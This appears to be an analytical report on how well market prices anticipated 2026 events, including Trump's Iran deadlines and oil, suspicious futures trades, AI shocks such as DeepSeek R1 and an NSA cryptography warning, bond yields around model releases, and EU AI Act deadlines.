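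Brent's 5.66 percent rise and the S&P 500's fall on 26 March both came before Trump's announcement. The Deep Dive reports them alongside the muted response to it, so they are easy to mistake for part of the reaction. Trump posted his message at 4:11 p.m. in New York, after US shares had stopped trading. The exchange had set Brent's closing price at 7:30 p.m. in London, which was 3:30 p.m. in New York that week. The reaction therefore consists of the brief dip after the post and any moves on the Friday.

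On that Friday, oil rose and US shares opened about 1 percent lower. Free Malaysia Today's *Oil climbs, stocks fall as markets see no end to war* reports a drone attack on Kuwait's main commercial port, a Chinese investigation into American trade practices, and a message from Iran repeating its demand for control of the strait. Some of this could have pushed oil up, so we can't tell from Friday's close how traders valued the extension. The first minutes after the post are better evidence, because much less other news could arrive in that time. Oil hardly moved in those minutes, and other news probably doesn't explain that weak reaction.

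The remaining two explanations are harder to separate. An extension rules out a strike at the old deadline, so in the first section's model the oil price should fall by p × (P_yes − P_no). Suppose traders put the chance of a strike at 0.40 and expect it to add $30 to the price. An extension then lowers oil by $12. If traders come to expect extensions and lower their estimate of the chance to 0.05, the fall is $1.50. If they still put it at 0.40 but think a strike would add only $4, because the strait will stay closed either way, the fall is $1.60. These last two falls are too similar to distinguish the explanations using the oil price alone.

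Before the first extension, Trump made his threat after oil had closed for the week. If the only news on Monday had been that he had withdrawn it for five days, Brent should have returned to roughly Friday's $112.19, but it fell to about $100. Some traders may already have feared an attack on power plants by Friday, but it is more likely that traders were reacting to Trump's claim of "productive conversations" with Iran, which raised hopes of an end to the war. The circumstances of the second extension were different. Iran had by then rejected the American ceasefire proposal, and *Trump extends his deadline for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (Gambrell and Rising, 2026) describes the two sides as at an impasse.

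Later price moves also fit the view that traders cared mainly about shipments. Brent fell 9 percent on 17 April, when Iran's foreign minister declared the strait open. It rose over the days when Trump extended the ceasefire, because the strait was still not open. Physical supply was very tight throughout. In Roytburg's first article, the analyst Rory Johnston put the supply loss at more than 15 million barrels a day, and Dubai crude for physical delivery cost $120 to $140 while US futures stayed below $100. Only 35 ships crossed the strait over the Easter weekend, compared with more than 150 a day before the war.

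There is also some evidence of learning. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the broker XTB, said on 27 March that traders were discounting the "daily torrent of posts" from the White House, though she also mentioned the closed strait. Deutsche Bank's index of pressure on Trump combined recent changes in share prices, bond yields, expected inflation and his approval rating. By 23 March it was at its highest since his second term began, so investors who watched it had a reason to expect him to retreat.

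Traders still took Trump's threats seriously. Brent rose almost 8 percent on 2 April, after a speech that raised fears of escalation. Lost hope for shipments is probably the larger part of the explanation, though traders had also learned to discount the threats somewhat. The price of a contract on whether the United States would hit a power plant by 27 March would have been better evidence. A price near 5 cents just before the second extension would have suggested learning, while one near 40 cents would have suggested that the closed strait mattered more.

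### The interim agreement and its collapse

Brent reached $126 on 30 April, fell as an agreement came closer, and dropped sharply after the two countries signed a memorandum on 17 June. The memorandum gave them 60 days to negotiate a final settlement and let ships use the strait without charge in the meantime. Tankers began moving again, and on 24 June Brent closed at $73.74, within about a dollar of its price just before the war.

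By early July traders were confident that the agreement would hold. Reuters' *Oil jumps over 4% to two-week high* (2026) reports that they had bet heavily on a further fall in prices. Until 6 July oil for delivery in three months cost more than oil for immediate delivery, which usually means that supplies are comfortable. HSBC had cut its forecast for the year's average price from $95 to $80, assuming that Gulf exports would return to normal by the end of September.

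Then three ships came under attack in the strait, and on 7 July the United States bombed Iran and withdrew its permission for sales of Iranian crude. Brent rose about 3 percent. The next day Trump said of the agreement, "I think it's over." Brent was above $78 that morning, according to ABC News' *Oil prices jump nearly 6%* (2026), and at $77.30 a few hours later. Oil for immediate delivery now cost $2.36 more than oil for delivery three months later. The United States restored its blockade on 14 July.

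This was the markets' clearest failure of the year to anticipate escalation. The 60 days still had almost six weeks to run, and prices showed little sign of danger in the week before the strikes. Oil then rose only about $6 over two days, whereas the closure of the strait had added $40 or more in the spring. Traders seem to have treated the breakdown as a setback in a peace process, but it began another five months of conflict.

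Share prices in July were of no use for judging how investors reacted to the Iran news, because nobody could reliably separate the effect of that news from worry about AI shares. On the morning of 8 July, S&P 500 futures slipped 0.1 percent, while South Korea's index fell 5.4 percent, mainly because investors were selling the makers of AI chips.

### The October threat

Oil was under $97 at the start of October and climbed all month. On Thursday 8 October it surged on media reports that the United States might strike Iran before the elections of 3 November. Trump then ruled out a strike before the vote, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump rules out new Iran attack before US midterm elections* (2026). Less than a day later he reversed himself, answering "We may" when asked whether strikes might still come before the vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump reverses stance on Iran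 strikes ahead of US midterms*.

Brent touched $111.99 on 20 October before closing at $108.79 (EconoTimes, *Brent Settles at $108.79 as Traders Weigh U.S.-Iran Talks*, 2026), and passed $117 on Friday 23 October. On Saturday, Trump was asked how close he was to ordering an attack and said "maybe tomorrow", though he also said a deal was possible. The US ambassador to Turkey had called a strike that weekend "absolutely" possible (Ira, *Trump Says U.S. Could Strike Iran as Soon as Sunday*, 2026). US shares were calm before Trump's remark, with the S&P 500 down 0.42 percent at the last close (24/7 Wall St., *Trump's Iran ultimatum*, 2026).

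No strike came, and by 2 November there was talk of a deal over the strait. Euronews' *Oil falls on Hormuz deal hopes* (2026) reports that oil fell even though Trump maintained his threat. DeCamp (2026), in *Ahead of Midterms, Trump Touts Drop in Oil Prices*, quotes a post in which Trump claimed oil was down almost $10 a barrel, "a record", because people no longer expected a war. It was not a record, since Brent had lost more than $14 on 8 April. DeCamp thought Trump was trying to calm markets before the midterms, and noted that the United States and its allies were still preparing for a bombing campaign.

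Trump had a reason to want cheaper oil before an election, and twice that month he softened his words after the price rose. The theory of feedback predicts this pattern, but a president who had never meant to strike before the vote would have said much the same. International Business Times' *Trump Says More Iran Strikes Are 'Highly Unlikely'* (2026) reports that oil fell again after the elections, and Brent was at $92.76 on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Oil Prices Settle Higher as Iran Reiterates Its Nuclear Material Position* (2026).

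The October rise in oil prices was a poor forecast of an American attack, but traders may not have been predicting one. Iran claimed on 22 October to have hit four commercial ships, and a projectile had earlier made a hole in a tanker off the Emirates. Traders had good reason to pay more for oil even if they thought Trump was bluffing.

By late November, Trump had moved his threat to 2027, saying he would resume attacks then if talks failed (The Irish Times' *Oil extends decline on signs of continuing US-Iran diplomacy* (2026)). Brent had its first monthly loss since June, partly because Gulf producers kept exporting despite attacks on tankers and Saudi ports (AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026)). On 1 December, Trump said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement, and oil rose 4.81 percent.

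Brent for February delivery rose by $4.35, from about $90.44 on 30 November to $94.79 on 1 December. The headline prices show a small fall, from $95.66 (AsiaOne) to $94.79 (EconoTimes, *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices*, 2026), because they are for different contracts. The first is for January delivery, a contract that expired on 30 November, and the second is for February. The fall in the table between 23 October and 11 November also spans a change of contract, so part of it may not reflect news.

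### Large oil trades before the announcements

Early on 23 March, about 15 minutes before Trump announced the first pause, traders sold futures on at least 6 million barrels of oil within two minutes, more than 8.5 times the usual volume. They also traded over $2 billion of S&P 500 futures. Anadolu Agency's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026) takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation.

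Anyone who knew a pause was coming would have wanted to sell oil and buy shares. If the oil sellers sold at roughly Friday's closing price and bought back at Monday's, they made about $70 million.

More such trades followed in April. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (2026) lists a sale of nearly $1 billion on 7 April, before the ceasefire, and others on 17 and 21 April, and puts the total at over $2.6 billion. The 13 percent fall in oil prices after the ceasefire would have earned the 7 April seller up to about $125 million. Reuters' *SUSPICIOUS TRADING* (2026) covers more exchanges and types of fuel, and puts well-timed bets in March and April at as much as $7 billion.

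The trading volume on 23 March was so unusual that its timing is hard to attribute to luck. The larger totals are weaker evidence because they come from a search for big trades before big announcements. Trump made announcements about Iran almost daily in those weeks, so a large sale could have come shortly before one by chance. Counting the equally large sales that no announcement followed would show how often that happens. The news that moved oil on 17 April came from Iran's foreign minister, so any leak that day may not have come from Washington.

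The official inquiries have not established who traded or what they knew. In April, Reuters reported in *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, was investigating. Reports in May described a second investigation, by federal prosecutors in New York. CFTC analysts identified the participants in the March trades and referred the case to the agency's enforcement staff. Bloomberg reported in October that Mel Gunewardena, an adviser to the agency's chairman, had told a supervisor to retract the referral and had taken over the analysis.

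The CFTC's enforcement director has since said the investigation remains open, and another official argued that the first findings were too narrowly focused on the United States. TRACE International's overview, dated 19 November, mentions no charges over the oil trades. The CFTC has punished one White House employee for a smaller offence. The employee, a teleprompter operator who made over $100,000 on Kalshi from advance knowledge of Trump's speeches, had to pay $172,000 and may not trade for three years.

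When forecasting what will happen at a deadline, it matters more when the trades were made than who made them. A 15-minute lead is useful only to other traders, as was the case with the late Polymarket bets before the February strike.

### Looking for the war in 48 price series

In *Closely spaced change-point detection with an application to geopolitical shocks*, Waychal, Laha and Sinha (2026) looked for change points, the dates on which a price's average level shifts abruptly, in 48 series ranging from oil and gas futures to energy shares and short-term government debt. They combined four existing methods with their own, which compares the average just after each day with the average just before it. They then compared the change points with a list of milestones in the conflict.

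Each series has two scores. Event sensitivity is the share of milestones that came with a change point, and event attribution is the share of change points linked to the conflict. Brent scored 0.78 on sensitivity and 0.80 on attribution. All the sensitivity scores are multiples of one ninth, which implies that there were nine milestones and that seven came with a change point in Brent. European gas futures also scored 0.78 on sensitivity, while the main US gas contract scored zero on both measures. This difference makes sense because American gas travels mostly by pipeline, while Europe buys gas that arrives by ship.

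The study also includes a check that weakens its result. Waychal and colleagues added six funds that hold safe short-term debt, which a war over the strait should barely affect. They say these funds cluster at the bottom for sensitivity, but two of them score 0.67, the same as US crude futures, and the six average 0.39. The method evidently finds a change point near many milestones even when the conflict is not the cause. Brent's 0.78 is therefore better compared with 0.39 than with zero, and the gap is still large enough to suggest a real effect.

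A second study, *A convolutional framework for detecting event-driven dynamics in energy price series* (2026), trained a classifier to recognise the effects of events on prices and ran it on six energy price series from 20 February to 20 July. It flagged an event in most time windows for Brent, diesel, jet fuel and two kinds of petrol. But each window covers 80 trading days, so the early March jump alone would appear in about 80 of the 103 windows. The researchers say the results don't measure accuracy.

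Neither study tests whether markets forecast events. Both treat a change point the same whether it falls the day before or the day after an extension, and whether the market moved in the right or wrong direction.

### Whether "expect an extension" would have done as well

Four of the eight deadlines in the table were extended, one ended in a ceasefire, and in one case Trump let the threat drop. In the other two cases, bombing came before the deadline. Always forecasting an extension would have been right half the time, and always forecasting "no attack by the deadline" would have been right six times.

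Oil did worse, if a rise before the date counts as a forecast of force and a fall or a low price as a forecast of calm. It was right in February, when it rose before the attack, and in late April, when it had fallen before Trump extended the ceasefire. It was wrong in late March, on 2 April, in July and in October, and it was flat on the eve of the ceasefire. The first power-plant threat came and went over a weekend, but the slump in Asian shares that Monday was also a false alarm. Oil was therefore right two times out of seven. This scoring is harsh, because a rise in oil can mean that traders have raised the chance of an attack from 0.10 to 0.20, and because the closed strait was pushing up the price regardless of the chance of an attack.

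The simple rule looks better in hindsight than it was, though. Nobody had a reason to adopt it in February, because Trump's only earlier nuclear ultimatum to Iran had ended in bombing. The eight dates all belong to one dispute between the same two governments, so they are closer to two or three independent cases than to eight. The rule also missed both attacks, and an airline or refinery that relied on it in February would have faced a 28 percent rise in Brent within a week.

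Correctly predicting an extension did not guarantee a profit. Selling Brent before the first extension gained about $12 a barrel, but selling at the close on 26 March, less than an hour before the second, lost $4.56 a barrel by the next evening.

Forecasting a 25 percent chance of attack at each of the eight dates would have earned a Brier score of about 0.19, better than the 0.25 for ruling out an attack every time (lower is better). The 25 percent forecast benefits from hindsight, because it equals the share of these cases that ended in force. But past ultimata would have suggested a range of 13 to 50 percent, so a forecaster could have chosen 25 percent in February.

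Oil prices gave a better forecast than the base rate of 0.25 only once, on the eve of the February attack, when they implied a probability of 0.30 to 0.49. In July the base rate was the better guide, because oil had fallen almost to its pre-war price and traders were betting that it would fall further.

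## What markets did before AI shocks

Oil traders usually had a date to watch in 2026, but technology investors seldom do, because AI companies publish models and findings when they are ready. Investors work out who gains and who loses only after publication. Polymarket's deadline ladders suggest that prices rarely indicate when unscheduled events will happen. For AI shocks, it is more useful to check what the public already knew, when prices moved, and whether any price moved first.

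### DeepSeek and the software shares

On Monday 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasoned almost as well as the best American ones. Anyone could download it and read a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it. US exchanges were closed that day for a holiday. Over the next three trading days shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, rose from about $138 to about $147, partly because of Stargate, a new plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. On Monday 27 January the shares fell 17 percent. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

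Nearly everything investors learned about the model on 27 January had been available a week earlier. DeepSeek had stated in December that the final training run of its previous model cost about $5.6 million. By that Monday, though, its free app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and the press had taken up the idea that cheap models would reduce demand for chips. Investors who drew that conclusion from the paper could have sold on any of the four trading days before then.

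Nvidia regained almost 9 percent the day after Monday's sell-off. The five largest US technology companies went on to spend $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about double that (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Much of that money buys chips, so investors' calm in the week after the release may have been a better forecast than the sell-off.

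The episode also shows how much an event study's result depends on its window. Nvidia gained about 7 percent over the first three trading days after R1's release but lost 14 percent over the first five.

Software shares had a similar shock a year later. On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released add-ons, including one for legal work, for Cowork, an agent for office tasks. On Tuesday 3 February Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell about 16 percent, and a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell about 6 percent.

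This time prices had moved beforehand, but slowly. Software shares had been falling since the previous autumn, as investors worried that customers would use AI agents instead of paying for subscriptions. Someone watching the shares in January would have known the direction of the risk but not when a sharp fall would come. The February fall wasn't wholly due to the add-ons, since Microsoft had lost about 10 percent on 29 January, after its quarterly results and before the add-ons were released.

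### Bitcoin and the cryptography warning

In December 2026 the important facts were secret. Bitcoin owners prove that coins are theirs with digital signatures, which rely on mathematics that is supposed to be practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who could forge these signatures could spend other people's coins.

Part of the danger had been public since 28 July, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

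On Wednesday 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had shared with the government. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

The prices below come from four news reports: Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*, Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) and *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

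| Time (GMT) | Bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Close on 2 December, the day of the NSA notice | $58,868 |
| 3 December, 02:04 | about $59,600 |
| 3 December, 06:34 | about $56,300 |
| Low on the morning of 3 December, New York time | $50,926 |
| 3 December, 20:45 | $51,912 |
| Low before the joint statement of 5 December | about $41,400 |
| After the joint statement | $44,600 |

The NSA's notice probably helped push down Bitcoin's price, but not immediately. Bitcoin was already below $60,000 before the notice because investors were worried about a rise in US interest rates and were taking money out of Bitcoin funds. The steep fall began on Wednesday night in America. That same night, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that officials had briefed him and that the findings were a "big deal". *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) adds that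 Prince suggested, in a post he later deleted, that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. It is impossible to tell from prices how much of the fall came from the notice and how much from the posts.

Interest rates are unlikely to have caused Bitcoin's fall. Causa Markets points out that the 10-year US government bond yield did not change on 3 December, the S&P 500 was flat, chip shares rose 3.4 percent and gold rose 2.6 percent. Traders who had bought Bitcoin with borrowed money deepened the fall, because exchanges closed more than $2 billion of bets in 24 hours, most of them that prices would rise. These forced sales better explain how fast Bitcoin fell than why it started falling.

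By Sabin's figures, bitcoin had fallen more than 40 percent since 4 September and about 25 percent in the last week alone, so it must have lost roughly a fifth of its value before that week began. People selling on leaked news would produce this pattern, but so would worries about interest rates. Early on 3 December, the owners of six addresses that had been idle for about 17 years moved some 300 bitcoins, worth $17.3 million, but this was after the notice and the sum was tiny for that market.

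The price is also a poor measure of the probability that somebody can break Bitcoin's signatures. Suppose traders thought on Wednesday that nobody could, and that Bitcoin would be worthless if somebody did. The price at 20:45 on Thursday then implies a probability of 0.12, and the low of $41,400 implies 0.30. If Bitcoin would lose only half its value, because developers could repair it, these probabilities double to 0.24 and 0.59. A partial loss is plausible, since Geoffrey Kendrick of Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoins, roughly a tenth of the total, are in the wallets most exposed to such an attack. In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026), the Bernstein analyst Gautam Chhugani likens Bitcoin's price to a prediction market on whether developers will upgrade in time, but Bitcoin lacks the known payout of a prediction-market contract.

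On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Bitcoin rose about 8 percent on the news because traders had feared worse. The investor Martin Shkreli had claimed that OpenAI could make ordinary computers match quantum ones on the relevant mathematics, which OpenAI researchers denied. The rebound recovered less than a fifth of bitcoin's fall since Wednesday's close. Neither company had named the affected algorithms.

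Sabin describes a similar scare in October over flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. Traders who learn from such scares will sell less at the next one, as they did with Trump's tariff threats, so a small fall in price will be weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Bond yields around model releases

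Nvidia, software and Bitcoin each reflect one consequence of AI. To measure what investors believe about AI as a whole, some economists use interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, and also if they expect it to kill them. In either case they have less reason to save. A textbook formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) shows why:

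r = ρ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything, g is the expected growth of consumption, σ is the uncertainty about that growth, and γ is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. If ρ is 1 percent, g is 2 percent, γ is 1, and h and σ are close to zero, the rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent, while a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would instead raise it to 8 percent. But if σ rose to 20 percent, the rate would fall to 1 percent, because people save more when they are less certain about future growth.

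Chow and his co-authors found that, across countries, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AGI soon. It also predicted that companies AI can replace should lose value while the owners of AI gain. The falls in software shares in 2026 fit that prediction.

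Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which measure real rates more directly, also fell. In *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025), an article on an earlier version of the study, they put the typical fall at more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points).

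*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports that the AI releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points. In the earlier study's model, that corresponds to a drop of 3 points in the yearly probability of bliss or doom. The size of this drop is the best reason to doubt that investors came to see those extremes as less likely. The yearly probability would have had to start at 3 percent or more, which adds up to at least 60 percent over 30 years, and few bond investors can have believed that at the start of 2023. The fall in yields could instead reflect a drop of 0.6 to 3 points in expected consumption growth. At the top of that range, investors who had expected growth of 2 percent would now expect consumption to shrink.

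Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and which the original sample mostly left out. His sample has 47 releases up to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 10 basis points for the median closed model and rose by about 10 for the median open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

Yields reacted in opposite directions to open and closed model releases, even though both kinds of model use much the same technology. This makes it harder to believe that yields track progress in AI. Björkegren considers that investors may care about who will profit, that open models may lead more firms to borrow and build their own systems, or that the two kinds of release may have happened to come at different moments for the bond market.

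The two studies also disagree on whether the falls were linked to AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi found that the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI, according to a crowdsourced forecast. Björkegren divided his releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI, and found no meaningful difference. His sample ended earlier and included more companies, so both results may be right for their data, but a real link to AI progress should hold in both samples.

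Random movement is large compared with these effects. The 10-year yield moved by about 7 basis points on a typical day in those years, or about 38 over 30 trading days. Even averaged over 30 releases, the error is about 7 basis points, so a fall of 10 would be only 1.4 times the error. Andrews and Farboodi report falls that are typically larger and pass several tests designed for small samples. However, overlap between windows weakens the evidence. Björkegren's 47 windows of 31 days total about 1,450 days, but the period contains only about 700 trading days. His regression accounts for the overlap by assuming that the effects of neighbouring releases add up.

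The more basic objection is that yields reflect risk and monetary policy as well as growth. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The 10-year yield fell from about 4.0 percent on 8 March to about 3.4 percent on 17 March because investors wanted safe assets and expected the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. A study of yields around the GPT-4 release would count that fall as a reaction to AI. Using the median across releases limits the distortion from one such case, but not from a series of releases in months when yields were falling for other reasons.

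PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* explains how AI could raise growth yet lower yields. Households may save more for fear of losing their jobs, and faster growth may improve government finances, so investors demand less extra yield to hold long-term bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a thetwocents newsletter written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields are bad news for AI optimists. If faster growth can either raise or lower yields, the direction of the move doesn't show what investors expect.

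The level of yields is also hard to interpret. The 10-year yield was 5.08 percent on 3 December 2026, up from about 3.5 percent in January 2023. By the 2023 argument, the rise could mean that investors now take transformative AI more seriously. But it could also reflect the Federal Reserve rate increase that traders expected on 9 December and the war with Iran, which had made oil expensive for most of the year.

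Wachter and Wachter use technology companies' spending instead of bond yields. These companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment, so the investment indicates how large a boom they expect. This is stronger evidence than a bond yield because the spending is about AI, but it reflects managers' beliefs, and a manager may spend heavily because rivals do.

### Contracts on AI products

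Event contracts let traders bet directly on AI events, such as when a company will release a model or whose model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month. One widely used ranking is LMArena, whose users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

Contracts on AI model releases can move a few days before the release. Björkegren notes that a contract on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before OpenAI released the model. The company did not hint at the date until 6 August. Traders may have had leaked information, but press reports in July had already pointed to an August release, so they may have worked out the timing themselves. Four days is a much longer lead than the 71 minutes before the bombing of Iran, and a launch is harder to hide than an air raid because business partners have to prepare for it. A fair assessment would also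 need to count the weeks in which the price rose and no model was released.

Accuracy overstates the usefulness of ranking contracts. Suppose one company leads on the first of the month and each of three rivals independently has a 0.10 chance of releasing something better before the month ends. The leader has a 0.73 chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of keeping its place. A forecaster who always picked the current leader would be right about three times in four but would miss every upset, like one who always predicts "no attack". The price of the leader's contract adds information only if it falls before a rival's release.

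Employees know release dates, and some have traded on what they know. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also reported that 13 new accounts had bet more than $300,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser in October 2025. The second case comes from a search for suspicious patterns, and as with the searches on military contracts, some of the clusters found this way will be luck. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is monitoring these markets, including contracts on company earnings.

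A company insider can also have more control over the outcome than a soldier. A manager who decides when to launch could buy the contract for a given week and then choose that week. The price would be a very accurate forecast, but outsiders would learn only what the manager had already decided.

### What differs from a military ultimatum

A government that issues an ultimatum makes the danger public, and outsiders can count the ships and aircraft it moves. In the cryptography case, only the two companies and the officials they told knew what the models had found until the notice, so prices could reflect the findings before then only if someone who knew about them traded. Even after 5 December, traders had to guess which algorithms were affected.

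Without a date, the danger doesn't peak on a particular evening, and traders can't see when it has passed. A contract that pays out if an algorithm is broken by the end of the year could expire worthless even though a laboratory had already found the weakness and not disclosed it.

Three past episodes are too few to give a base rate. Even if prices gave no warning of any of them, the general rate of warning could still be 63 percent, because at that rate three misses in a row would happen one time in twenty. The episodes also differ greatly, since one was a published model, one a new product and one a secret discovery.

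Oil is the obvious asset to buy before an attack on Iran. AI shocks have no equivalent, because the same advance can help one company and hurt another. Chip shares crashed after R1 and rose on the day Bitcoin fell to a two-year low. Cybersecurity shares fell in February 2026, when Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in software, and Yahoo Finance described them as soaring on 3 December, after the NSA's warning. An investor who bet against chip makers to hedge against AI shocks would have lost money during the real shock in December.

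Markets can't price the largest dangers in the usual way. The implied probability, q = pm / (pm + 1 − p), depends on m, the relative value of a dollar after the event, which is above 1 for a war. If AI killed everyone, a dollar would be worth nothing afterwards, so m and q would both be 0 however large p was, because nobody would pay for a contract that no one could collect on. Great abundance would also lower q, but by less. If p is 0.30 and an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to people who have become rich, q is only 0.04.

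A contract can also fail to pay in a smaller disaster. Polymarket pays winners in tokens protected by the same kind of digital signature as Bitcoin. Someone who correctly bet that an AI would break such signatures would receive tokens that a thief could steal.

Interest rates avoid part of this problem, because a person who expects a catastrophe can borrow money and spend it now without needing a later payout. But lenders want collateral, and the borrower must repay if the world survives. Even if a few well-informed people were certain a catastrophe was coming, they might be unable to borrow enough to move the yield on US government debt.

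## Deadlines in AI policy and how to forecast them

AI policy, unlike most AI shocks, often comes with announced dates. A law names the day its rules begin to apply, an agency sets a day for companies to comply, or a minister gives a company a few days to act. Anyone can check in official documents whether these dates were kept or changed, but few of them had a market price.

### Thirteen dates and what became of them

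The table lists thirteen well-known AI policy dates in Europe and the United States since the start of 2025. A date counts as kept if the rule took effect, or the issuer imposed the punishment, by that day. The dates are not a random sample, and they exclude the sale of TikTok, which is in the earlier tally of twelve disputes.

| Date | Set by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on some uses of AI, 2 February 2025 | EU law | Kept |
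| Rules for general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | EU law | Kept |
| Enforcement of those rules, 2 August 2026 | EU law | Kept |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 August 2026 | EU law | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems inside products, 2 August 2027 | EU law | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| National test schemes for AI, 2 August 2026 | EU law | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
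| Marking of AI-made content, 2 August 2026 | EU law | Postponed to 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems, April 2025 | European Commission | Missed, then moved to August 2025 |
| The same standards, August 2025 | European Commission | Missed |
| US rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, 15 May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Dropped two days earlier |
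| Later parts of that rule, 15 January 2026 | US Commerce Department | Dropped with the rest |
| Chip tariff "over the next week", April 2025 | Trump | Missed; a narrower tariff followed in January 2026 |
| Anthropic to lift its limits on military use, 27 February 2026 | US defence secretary | Punishment imposed |

The seven dates set in law come from the EU's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and border control. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline that its publisher still updates, confirms the first three dates.

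The other four moved because of one amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member governments failed to agree on it in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

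The delay was foreseeable long before that. Companies were meant to prove compliance by following technical standards, and Europe's standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for writing them, seven months before the Commission proposed a postponement. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, and the bodies are still working on the rest, which is a reason to doubt the new date of 2 December 2027 too.

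The US government cancelled one AI policy deadline by press release. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, required licences to send advanced chips, or the weights of the strongest models, to much of the world. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, and promised a replacement.

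The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a repeal for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), notes that the web version of the 2025 release had "announced" a rescission while the PDF had only "initiated" one. Commerce repealed the rule in November 2026, when it issued a new chip rule (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). A contract paying out if the government rescinded the rule by the end of 2025 would have invited a dispute, because the rule was still legally in effect but companies had been free to ignore it since May 2025.

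The authorities kept three of the seven dates set by law, none of the four set by agencies and one of the two announced by leaders. These counts are too small to show whether the kind of date matters. If it made no difference, the three kept dates among the eleven set by law or by agencies would still all be dates set by law about one time in five. The cases also overlap, since one amendment moved four dates. If each decision is counted once, the authorities kept the date in four of eight cases.

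Forecasters may find it more useful to ask what happens to a deadline if nobody acts. A date set in law takes effect unless legislators pass another law in time, and doing that took the EU eight months of public argument. Standards are ready only if committees finish writing them, and a tariff takes effect only if the president signs an order. Legal dates can still move, but people who follow the legislation get months of warning, whereas companies preparing for the diffusion rule got two days.

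### What prices showed beforehand

No market price seems to have been useful for forecasting the EU dates. No large listed company's value depends mainly on when the high-risk rules begin, and any event contracts on the subject attracted little notice.

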